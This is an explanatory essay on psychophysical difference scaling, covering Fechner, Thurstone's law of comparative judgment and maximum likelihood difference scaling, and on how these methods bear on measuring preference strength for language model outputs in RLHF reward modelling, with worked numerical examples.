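# Psychophysical Difference Scaling and the Measurement of How Much People Prefer One Language Model Output to Another

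## Which output is better, and by how much

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that studies how sensations relate to the physical stimuli that cause them, such as how bright a lamp looks given the light it emits. The German scientist Gustav Fechner founded the field in 1860 with *Elements of Psychophysics*. One of its oldest problems is how to measure the difference between two sensations. People can easily say that one grey patch looks lighter than another, but it is harder to put a meaningful number on how much lighter. The methods psychologists developed for doing this are called difference scaling.

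People who train language models have a version of the same problem. They show someone two outputs, which are texts a model produced in answer to the same prompt, and the person picks the better one. The choice shows which output the person prefers but not the preference strength, which is how much they prefer it.

### From choices to scores

Developers use these picks in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each output a score. Third, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

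Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an output into a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links those numbers to people's choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers output i to output j:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is one half. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice, averaged over all the pairs. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would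 not change any predicted choice.

A reward model produces distances, but these may not measure how strongly people prefer one output to another. The formula ties distance to how often people choose one output over the other, and most datasets don't record that frequency. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a typical dataset holds a single comparison per pair of outputs, and one vote can't show whether people would split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. A reward model therefore has to infer distance by generalising across other comparisons, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*.

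### Why direction is not enough

Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an AI system that must choose between two actions. The safe action always has a mediocre result, while the risky one usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Everyone agrees on how the three results rank, but the ranking alone is not enough to decide which action to take.

Suppose the risky action turns out well nine times in ten and ends in catastrophe otherwise. If the catastrophe is scored 0 and the good result 10, the risky action is worth 9 on average. The system should then take the risk if the mediocre result is scored 5, but not if it is scored 9.5. The three results are in the same order in both cases, so knowing their order is not enough to decide. The decision depends on the ratio of two differences, and the system should take the risk when the difference between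 mediocre and good is more than one ninth of the difference between catastrophe and mediocre.

Counting wins can also favor the worse model when no gambles are involved. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models compared on three prompts. One corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, and the other has better spelling and style on the remaining two. The stylish model wins two votes to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, the model that corrected the error is far better. They prove more generally that no training algorithm that receives only the winner of each comparison can always find the most preferred model among those available.

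They also looked for such trade-offs in a real training run with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts they tracked, loss ended higher than it started. Training traded higher loss on some prompts for lower loss on others, and the data contained no information about which prompts mattered.

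Recording how strongly people prefer one output to another can also reduce labelling effort. If someone strongly prefers output X to output Z but only weakly prefers X to Y, we can infer that they prefer Y to Z without asking them to compare the two.

### Five answers and three kinds of scale

Suppose a language model gives five answers, A to E, to one prompt. Each has a scale value, ψ, that represents how good the answer seems to a particular person. The true values are A = 0, B = 1, C = 1.5, D = 3 and E = 6. In practice nobody can observe these values directly, so we invent them here to check what a given method would recover.

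A person's judgment of the same answer varies from one reading to the next. On one reading B may seem slightly better than usual and C slightly worse, so the person picks B. Psychophysicists call this random variation noise. In the example, each answer's perceived value varies independently around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.71. The variance of the difference between two independent values is the sum of their variances, and 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1, so the perceived difference between any two answers varies with a standard deviation of 1. One unit of ψ is therefore one standard deviation of the noise in a comparison.

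The conclusions we can draw from numbers like these depend on the kind of scale they form. A British scientific committee spent seven years considering whether sensation can be measured, but its members did not resolve their disagreements. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens then proposed what became the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

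On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so any transformation that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Stevens's example is temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so only the unit can change. The table applies two transformations to the five answers.

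| Answer | ψ | 2ψ + 10 | ψ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 13 | 2.25 |
| D | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 22 | 36 |

In the ψ column, the step from D to E is three times the step from A to B. Doubling the values and adding 10 keeps that ratio (6 to 2). Squaring the values keeps their order but makes the step from D to E 27 times the step from A to B. Purely ordinal data give no grounds for choosing between the columns.

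Ratios of the values themselves have no meaning on an interval scale. E's value is twice D's in the ψ column but only 1.375 times D's in the next one, so we can't say that E is "twice as good" as D. We can still say that one step is three times as large as another, and the choice between the safe and the risky action needed only a ratio of differences like this. Stevens wrote that most psychological measurement aims at an interval scale and sometimes achieves it.

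### Just noticeable differences and the middle grey

Psychophysicists who study lamps or weights can start from a physical quantity. They call the function that turns physical intensity into perceived magnitude the transducer. No one can observe it directly, so they infer it from people's behavior.

Fechner originally measured sensation using the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. Noise makes this threshold imprecise, so experimenters define it by convention, for example as the difference at which people identify the stronger of two stimuli 75% of the time. Measuring one such threshold takes 100 to 150 trials, according to *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* (Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent, 2026). Fechner treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and added the steps up to form a scale. For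 many senses, the threshold is roughly a fixed fraction of the starting intensity, a regularity called Weber's law. If the fraction is 10%, the first three steps up from an intensity of 100 are at 110, 121 and 133.1. Equal steps in sensation then correspond to equal ratios of intensity, so sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity.

The weak point is the assumption that steps that are equally easy to detect also feel equally large. Suppose a person's perceived loudness is exactly proportional to intensity, and their noise also grows in proportion. Their threshold at 1,000 is then ten times their threshold at 100, consistent with Weber's law. Adding up the thresholds as equal steps gives a logarithmic curve, even though the true transducer is a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases with identical just noticeable differences, where one transducer is straight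 and the other flattens out.

In 1872 the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau introduced the method of bisection, in which observers directly judge how large differences look. They divide a range of greys into two steps that look equal. The greys are all easy to tell apart, so the task does not depend on whether observers can detect a difference. Plateau reported that the middle grey remained the middle when the lighting changed.

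Heller (2001), in *Bisection with achromatic colors*, tested Plateau's finding about lighting with twelve people, and it held for only five. Nine of the twelve, including some for whom Plateau's finding failed, bisected consistently by another test, called bisymmetry. In this test, a person divides four greys into two pairs, finds the middle grey of each pair, and then finds the middle of those two greys. Pairing the original four differently should lead to the same final grey.

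Fechner came to rely on bisection. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he argued that if the step from black to grey looks equal to the step from grey to white, we can call each step 1 and the whole 2, and so begin to build a scale. He also cited astronomers, who had sorted stars into classes separated by equal-looking steps of brightness long before anyone could measure starlight. Once they could measure it, the steps turned out to correspond to equal ratios of light. He thought readers who doubted that just noticeable differences are equal could rely on this evidence instead.

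A critic might object that the whole difference, when someone judges it directly, need not seem twice as large as each half. Fechner replied that it is twice as large by definition. This reply is the least convincing part of his case. A definition can fix what "twice" means, but only experiments can show whether a person's judgments of the halves agree with their judgment of the whole.

### Who supplies the numbers

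Stevens later championed magnitude estimation, a much more direct method in which people give the numbers themselves. An experimenter might play a tone, call its loudness 10, and ask the listener to rate other tones in proportion, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets a 20.

Magnitude estimation and ordinary rating scales are direct methods. In indirect methods, people only put things in order, and a researcher infers the numbers from a model of how people make such judgments. Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, distinguish the two by how much of the scale's construction the researcher entrusts to the person.

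Direct methods such as magnitude estimation can recover a person's transducer only if we assume that the person uses numbers in proportion to what they feel. Suppose one listener's sensation grows in proportion to intensity, but this listener reports the square root of the sensation. Another listener's sensation grows as the square root of intensity, and this listener reports it faithfully. Both produce the same data. Rating scales have further problems, including coarse resolution, a good deal of random error, and a tendency for people to avoid the ends of the scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) warn that annotators who agree on which output is better may still give inconsistent scores.

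Some indirect methods ask people to order the stimuli themselves, as in Louis Thurstone's model, where distances come from how often people disagree about the order. Others ask people to order the differences between stimuli, which is harder. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model is also an indirect method, since annotators only choose and the scores are calculated from their choices. The inferred numbers depend on the model being roughly right. Indirect methods are also slower, and Reisenzein and Junge, who favour them for research on emotions, grant that they take more effort than ratings and do not suit every setting.

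### What "how much better" can mean

It is still unclear what the numbers are supposed to measure, because "how much better" can mean how reliably people tell two outputs apart, how large the difference feels, or how much is at stake. People arguing about preference strength can easily switch from one meaning to another.

In the five-answer example, how reliably the person picks one answer over another does not measure how much better it feels to them. The person picks D over A almost every time, because the true difference is three standard deviations of the noise. They also pick E over A almost every time, though that difference is twice as large. If the noise were cut to a tenth and the true values stayed the same, the person would almost always pick C over B, whereas before they often chose B. The gap between C and B would still be half a unit.

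The stakes of a choice are distinct from both vote share and the felt size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements that would each win nearly 100% of votes: removing an obvious spelling error, and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, equal vote shares mean equal score differences, so the two improvements count the same. A reader who recognises the bad advice would presumably feel that correcting it is the larger improvement. But felt size can also fail to reflect the stakes, since a hurried reader may see almost no difference between two answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug.

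The example of the safe and risky actions and the example of the two models are both about stakes. Bradley-Terry scores are based on reliability, while difference scaling is meant to measure felt size. Whitfill and Slocum try to measure stakes by asking people what they would pay for an improvement. Felt size may still be a useful proxy for stakes, and it has one clear advantage over reliability: it can keep growing after nearly everyone agrees which output is better, when reliability can barely increase.

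## Thurstonian scaling: distance inferred from disagreement

People who compare two similar things many times do not always pick the same one. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure distance. The more evenly the choices divide, the closer together the two things are. This method, called Thurstonian scaling, needs no physical measurement of the items, so in principle it can handle language model outputs. Thurstone meant it for handwriting, children's drawings and opinions as well as for weights and shades of grey. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models is a close variant of it.

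### The law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone assumed that an item seems a little better or worse each time a person looks at it. The perceived values of item i are normally distributed around its scale value ψᵢ, with a standard deviation σᵢ that is larger for more ambiguous items. The person picks i over j whenever i has the higher perceived value at that moment.

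The difference between two such values is also normally distributed. Its mean is ψᵢ − ψⱼ and its variance is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The person picks i when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\psi_i - \psi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Thurstone's law is this formula run backwards. If xᵢⱼ is the number whose Φ equals the observed share of choices for i, then

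$$\psi_i - \psi_j = x_{ij}\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

The correlation r is positive if, for example, a generous mood leads someone to overrate both handwriting specimens at once, and negative if a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse.

Perceived values are normally distributed on Thurstone's scale by definition. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing of the items that makes the fluctuations in one person's perceived values normal. The definition can still be tested, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal for one item must do the same for its neighbours.

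In its full form the law has more unknowns than equations, since every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone simplified it in stages, which he labelled Cases I to V. In Case V, the simplest, the correlation is zero and every item has the same noise σ. The law shrinks to

$$\psi_i - \psi_j = 1.4142\,\sigma\,x_{ij}$$

In the example of the five answers, σ is 0.71, so the multiplier is 1 and the distance equals x. B beats A 84% of the time, so they are 1 unit apart. C beats B 69% of the time, so they are half a unit apart. C should then be 1.5 units above A and beat it 93% of the time. An experimenter can check this prediction against the votes.

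### The same idea with a logistic curve

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from the same reasoning if the noise in the perceived difference has a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. The two distributions look similar, but the logistic has heavier tails. The distance between two items is then the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for the better item. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula this way for reward models.

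*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) calls the differences between the two models minor. That is true for items that are close together. The table uses each curve to convert the exact vote shares from the five-answer example to distances. The logistic distances are rescaled so that B is 1 unit above A in both columns.

| Pair | Share of votes | Distance, normal curve | Distance, logistic curve |
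|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 84.1% | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | 93.3% | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| D over A | 99.87% | 3 | 3.96 |
| E over A | 99.9999999% | 6 | 12.4 |

From the same votes, the normal curve puts E twice as far from A as D is, and the logistic curve puts E more than three times as far.

In principle, the votes could show which curve is right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if each item can be assigned one positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two items' numbers. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds are 5.30 to 1 for B over A and 2.24 to 1 for C over B, so under Bradley-Terry C would beat A by 11.9 to 1, or 92.2% of the time. The true figure is 93.3%, because the example's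 noise is normal. Distinguishing the two takes thousands of votes on a single pair, but a typical preference dataset has only one vote per pair.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when the condition fails, training favors the Bradley-Terry scores whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the real ones. Training is therefore meant to recover how often people choose each output. The distances come from the curve someone picked to convert those frequencies into scores.

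### What fifty votes can show

No experiment measures a vote share to nine decimal places. Suppose the person in the example compares each pair fifty times. A beats D about once in 740 comparisons and E about once in a billion. All fifty votes favor D over A 93% of the time, and all fifty practically always favor E over A. Both pairs usually come out 50 to 0, so the votes can't show that E is twice as far from A as D is.

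Thurstone's formula gives an infinite distance when a vote is unanimous. Maximum likelihood estimation, the standard alternative, finds the distances that make the observed votes most probable. A 50 to 0 result has a probability of about 0.02% if the true distance is 1, 32% if it is 2, 93% if it is 3, and almost 100% if it is 6. The result therefore rules out short distances but barely helps distinguish 3 from 6, or 6 from 600.

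Comparisons with the answers in between make it possible to place D on the scale, but not E. Votes between A and B, B and C, and C and D are usually mixed, so each distance can be estimated, and the estimates add up to about 3. E's nearest neighbour is D, which is 3 units away, so votes on that pair usually split 50 to 0 as well, which makes the estimated distance infinite. If D gets one vote, the estimate falls to 2.05, so no result of fifty votes can give the true distance of 3.

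Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who work on image quality, simulated a thousand experiments with items two units apart to test how unanimous votes affect distance estimates. Plain maximum likelihood overestimated the distances, and leaving out the unanimous pairs underestimated them. They correct for this with a prior, an assumption about which distances are plausible before looking at a particular pair. To build it, they treat each unanimous result as if it had just missed being unanimous, calculate how likely each distance would be for each pair, and average these likelihoods over all the pairs in the experiment. The fit then gives less weight to distances that are improbable under this average.

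The prior reduced the bias in their simulations. But it is the same for every pair, so it gives no reason to make one distance twice the other when both pairs come out 50 to 0. An earlier prior, which assumed that quality scores are normally distributed, narrowed the confidence intervals and made the estimates less accurate. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against relying on the method once one item wins more than 91% of the votes. Of the ten pairs in the five-answer example, only A with B and B with C fall within that limit.

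Reward models have the same problem. When all raters prefer the same output in a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap in scores widens, so the votes put no upper limit on the gap. The final gap depends on when training stops, any penalty for large scores, and what the model generalises from other pairs.

### Distance and noise in a single number

The second problem is that a vote share, even from unlimited votes, gives only the distance between two items divided by the noise in comparing them. This is harmless if the noise is the same for every pair, because the noise then serves as the unit, and the unit of an interval scale is arbitrary. But if the noise varies from pair to pair, two pairs can have the same vote share even though the items in one are further apart than the items in the other.

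Thurstone illustrated this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* with three specimens of handwriting. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. The spread of judges' opinions grows by half from A to B and by half again from B to C, so B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. Case V, which assumes the same spread for every specimen, would make the two steps equal. Thurstone thought equal spread was a fair assumption for lifted weights, which look alike and which careful experimenters keep at the same temperature. He thought it "hardly likely" for English compositions, and a language model's output is much more like a composition than a weight.

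Case III allows each item its own noise, so it can handle the handwriting example. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone described a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V. But some combinations of distance and noise produce the same choices, so no criterion based on choices can distinguish them.

Aguilar and colleagues work through a family of such cases for physical stimuli. Suppose the transducer is a power law, so that a stimulus of intensity s has the perceived magnitude s^α, and the noise is a fixed fraction g of that magnitude. A small increase Δs raises the perceived magnitude by αs^(α−1)Δs. A person just notices the increase when it is about as large as the noise, gs^α. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

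$$\frac{\Delta s}{s} = \frac{g}{\alpha}$$

The left-hand side is the Weber fraction, the proportional increase a person can just notice. Discrimination experiments measure this fraction, so they determine the ratio of g to α but not either number separately. The table lists four observers who can all just notice a 10% increase. Its last column compares how large two steps in intensity feel to each of them.

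| Transducer | Noise | Weber fraction | Step from 200 to 400, relative to step from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log s | constant, 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| s^0.5 | 0.05 × magnitude | 10% | 1.41 |
| s | 0.1 × magnitude | 10% | 2 |
| s² | 0.2 × magnitude | 10% | 4 |

An experimenter who assumes constant noise, as in Case V, will arrive at the first row whichever row is true.

The same ambiguity arises without a physical stimulus. Replacing every perceived value v of the five answers with e^v leaves the higher answer higher in every comparison, so the person makes exactly the same choices. But the typical values of the answers become 1, 2.7, 4.5, 20 and 403, and the step from D to E is now 223 times the step from A to B instead of 3 times. The only reason to prefer the original scale is that its noise is normal, which is how Thurstone defined the scale. Normal noise doesn't guarantee that the scale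 matches how large the differences feel. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to ask people about the differences themselves, as in maximum likelihood difference scaling (MLDS).

### When the disagreement is between people

So far the noise has come from inconsistency in one person's judgments. Preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgments of the same pair by the same person. They pool votes from many people, so the calculation treats differences of opinion as noise.

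Thurstone allowed judgments from different people to be pooled, and he pooled them himself in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. His one condition, stated in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, was that the judges must not divide into groups that favor or dislike particular features of the items. Readers of language model outputs often divide in this way. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites earlier analyses that traced much of the disagreement in preference datasets to vague tasks, response style and refusals rather than to annotators' mistakes.

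In a hypothetical example, a hundred readers compare an answer containing a typo with a corrected copy. All of them slightly prefer the corrected copy, but two misread and vote for the other, leaving 98 votes for the correction. The same readers then compare two replies to a request for a joke about religion, one that tells the joke and one that declines. Fifty-five strongly prefer the joke and 45 strongly prefer the refusal. Case V gives a distance of 2.05 for the typo and 0.13 for the joke, so the typo appears to matter sixteen times as much, even though every reader felt more strongly about the joke.

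The 0.13 is arguably the group's net preference, since strong feelings on both sides nearly cancel out, and a developer who must choose one behavior for everybody could reasonably want to know it. But the net preference inferred from votes can also be wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people prefer the second of two outputs by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The average preference favors the first output by 0.6, assuming that the two groups' units are comparable. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority votes for the second output 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the second output wins with 56% of the vote. *The Sign Estimator* describes a similar distortion, in which the standard way of pooling preferences can give weak or uncertain ones too much influence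 and strong ones too little.

Collecting more anonymous votes does not help explain an even split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such a split is compatible with at least three situations: every reader may be wavering, half may firmly prefer each output, or nobody may have a preference and the forced choice makes them pick at random. A developer would want to respond differently to each, for example by averaging out the noise in the first case and personalising the model in the second.

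Asking the same people twice does help distinguish the three situations. Two different readers disagree half the time in all of them. One reader's two answers also differ half the time if the reader is wavering or tossing a coin, but never if the reader has a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates of disagreement measures exactly how much of the disagreement is persistent. Allowing people to answer "no preference" then separates coin-tossing from wavering. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

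Repeated votes still do not measure how strongly a reader prefers one output to another. A reader who always picks British spelling over American but hardly cares votes as consistently as a reader who always rejects an insulting reply.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when annotators have different tastes, binary comparisons are not enough to identify the types of annotator in the group. Identifying the types requires rankings of three or more outputs, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training by Raheja and Pochhi (2026).

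For example, suppose each annotator judges only one pair from the outputs X, Y and Z. In one population, half the annotators rank them X, Y, Z and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so the pairwise judgments can't distinguish them. But Y is everyone's second choice in the first population, and X is in the second. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know which output is the second choice, and full rankings would show this.

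### Strength read from reward models

Developers without repeated votes have sometimes estimated preference strength from reward models' scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same public dataset of binary choices, changing only the order of the training examples. They defined the strength of each preference as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, averaged over the ten models.

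The results looked plausible. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a reply that supplied it. The scores of two nearly identical questions about a user's running plans differed by 0.0027. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average difference was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected output higher despite being trained on the opposite label.

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading language model, label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. This is good evidence that the gap can help find mislabelled pairs, and reversing the labels of the lowest-scoring pairs did improve the reward model. But the evidence concerns only which output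 is better, since nobody asked people how much better it was. Pairs that differed only by a corrected typo would also produce high agreement with GPT-4, even if people cared little about the typo. And because the ten models differed only in the order of their training data, the spread in their scores could not represent differences between people.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, also started from binary labels and needed continuous scores. They first discarded the pairs where an existing reward model's scores contradicted the human label, about 25% of the data, then used the remaining scores as training targets for a small additional model. Some of the discarded labels were presumably mistakes. But if readers split 55 to 45 over a pair and the dataset holds one vote, that vote goes against the majority 45% of the time. Such a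 filter is therefore likely to remove many contested pairs, including ones where people on both sides feel strongly.

### Close items and shared noise

Thurstonian scaling works well, and is cheap, when items are close together, readers want roughly the same thing, and the noise is similar throughout. The best argument for using it is that many practical comparisons meet these conditions. People also find it easier to choose between two items than to give scores, and they do not have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite a study of image quality in which Thurstonian distances tracked people's direct ratings more closely than simple vote counts did.

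The method is most efficient when experimenters compare only neighbouring items. Ten items make 45 pairs but only nine pairs of neighbours, and in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations, comparing only neighbours gave similarly accurate results for the same total number of votes. Votes on close pairs are also more informative. Thurstone had noted that a 99% share and a 55% share are not equally reliable. Based on the standard errors, a vote on the 55% pair carries about nine times as much information about distance as a vote on the 99% pair.

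An experimenter could therefore place answer E by adding two answers between D and E, each 1 unit from the next, and collecting fifty votes on each of the three steps. The three estimated distances would add up to about 3, with a standard error of 0.37. If all 150 votes compared D with E directly, they would be unanimous 82% of the time, and a unanimous result sets no upper limit on the distance.

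The repair requires someone to find or write outputs of the right intermediate quality, and the noise has to be the same at every step. If readers' judgments were twice as noisy between D and E as between A and B, each of the three steps would really be 2 units long, but the votes would be the same. When items are too far apart to link this way, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend difference scaling, in which people see two pairs and judge which pair shows the larger difference.

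## Quadruple judgments and maximum likelihood difference scaling

In a quadruple judgment, a person looks at two pairs of items and says which pair shows the larger difference. These judgments can be informative even when everyone votes for the same answer in each pair. For example, people may all agree that answer E is better than D and that B is better than A, but be unsure which improvement is larger. Maloney and Yang introduced maximum likelihood difference scaling (MLDS) in *Maximum likelihood difference scaling* (2003). It uses that uncertainty to estimate how far apart the items in a set are.

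Psychologists were comparing differences long before 2003, often with sounds. Parker and Schneider (1974), in *Nonmetric scaling of loudness and pitch using similarity and difference estimates*, had listeners estimate how similar or how different pairs of tones were. Their analysis used the order of the estimates rather than their size. With both kinds of estimate, loudness grew roughly as the 0.26 power of sound pressure, so doubling the pressure made a tone about 20% louder.

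Schneider also worked with direct comparisons of loudness differences, and published a way to analyse them in *A technique for the nonmetric analysis of paired comparisons of psychological intervals* (1980). The technique scored a scale by the proportion of the listener's judgments that the scale reproduced. Reisenzein and Junge point out that the early methods had no statistical model. A simple count treats all mismatches alike. In the five-answer example, someone who says that A and B differ more than C and D has misjudged a close comparison, since the true differences are 1 and 1.5. It would be a much stranger mistake to say that A and B differ more than C and E, since those differences are 1 and 4.5. MLDS gives each judgment a probability, so the stranger mistake counts more heavily against a scale.

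### How the model works

An experimenter begins with stimuli whose order is known. Image researchers usually get this order by altering one picture by increasing amounts. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) describes this setup, which assumes that a larger alteration looks more different from the original. Here we assume that the order of answers A to E is known, which is a much bigger assumption for real texts.

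On each trial, the observer sees two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), and says which pair differs more. Shi and Eskew (2023), in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, report that asking which pair is more similar does not always produce the reverse of the answers given when asking which is more different.

MLDS assumes that the observer compares the lengths of the two differences, with some noise:

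$$\Delta = |\psi_d - \psi_c| - |\psi_b - \psi_a| + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The observer chooses c and d when Δ is above zero, and otherwise chooses a and b. If δ is the difference in lengths without the noise, the probability of choosing c and d is Φ(δ/σ).

In the five-answer example, the noise in a vote between two answers has a variance of 1. A quadruple judgment involves four answers, so its noise has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The difference between D and E is 3 and the difference between A and B is 1, so δ is 2. The person judges D–E to be larger with probability Φ(2/1.41), or 0.92. For C–D against A–B, δ is 0.5, so the probability is 0.64.

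The extra noise in quadruple judgments is useful. Fifty votes between D and E usually come out 50 to 0. Fifty comparisons of the D–E difference with the A–B difference would include about four judgments that A–B is larger, and those four help estimate how much larger D–E is.

Quadruple judgments can also distinguish scales that votes can't. Replacing every perceived value v with e^v left all of the person's votes unchanged, but it changes the quadruple judgments. Someone with the transformed values would judge C–D to be larger than A–B almost 90% of the time, instead of 64%.

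### Fitting the scale

To fit a scale, we need the probability of the answers the observer actually gave. Let R be 1 if the observer chose c and d on a trial, and 0 if they chose a and b. The probability of the first answer is Φ(δ/σ), and the probability of the second is 1 − Φ(δ/σ). We can write both cases as one expression by using R and 1 − R as exponents, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1. Multiplying over all n trials gives the likelihood:

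$$L = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \Phi\left(\frac{\delta_k}{\sigma}\right)^{R_k}\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\delta_k}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{1-R_k}$$

MLDS looks for the scale values and the σ that make L as large as possible.

Most researchers do this with a free R package, which Knoblauch and Maloney described in *MLDS* (2008). The package's guide codes the answers as above but swaps the two exponents in its formula. As printed, the formula would favor scales that predict the opposite of the observer's answers. The guide's regression version of the model is correct. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019) also gives a correct likelihood, but it reverses the coding of the two answers.

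Suppose the person compares A–B with D–E ten times and chooses D–E nine times. Under the true scale, the probability of that exact sequence of answers is 0.92⁹ × 0.08, or about 0.04. Under a scale that made the two differences equal, it would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the answers are nearly forty times as probable under the true scale.

The result is an interval scale, so its zero and unit are arbitrary, and researchers usually set the lowest stimulus to 0 and the highest to 1. With p stimuli, fixing these two values leaves p − 2 scale values and σ to estimate. Changing the unit changes σ in proportion. On this scale the five answers are at 0, 0.17, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and σ is 0.24.

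A value of 1 does not mean that E is a perfect answer, and a second person's scale would also run from 0 to 1 even if that person hardly cared about the difference between A and E. The scale can instead use σ as its unit, which puts E at 4.24. Maloney and Knoblauch (2020) note in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance* that the height of the scale then also shows how consistent the observer was. Neither version is in just noticeable differences, which *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) considers a drawback for image quality work.

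### The same model as a regression

Because the experimenter knows the order of the stimuli, we can label each quadruple so that a < b < c < d. Both differences are then positive and the absolute values disappear:

$$\delta = \psi_d - \psi_c - \psi_b + \psi_a$$

This is a weighted sum of the scale values, with weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1 for the four stimuli being judged and 0 for every other stimulus. MLDS is therefore a probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes with the normal curve. Each judgment is one row of data, the weights are the predictors, and the estimated coefficients are the scale values.

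Haghiri and colleagues warn that the original likelihood, with its absolute values, can have several peaks, so a computer may settle on one that is not the highest. The regression also avoids this problem, because the probit likelihood without absolute values has no false peaks, but it requires the assumed order to be right.

Five answers make five quadruples in which the two pairs do not overlap. For each quadruple, the table gives the weights and the percentage of judgments that favor the second pair. The last column gives the x for which Φ(x) equals that percentage.

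| Pairs compared | A | B | C | D | E | Second pair judged larger | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 64% | 0.35 |
| A–B and C–E | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 99.3% | 2.47 |
| A–B and D–E | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 92% | 1.41 |
| A–C and D–E | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 86% | 1.06 |
| B–C and D–E | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 96% | 1.77 |

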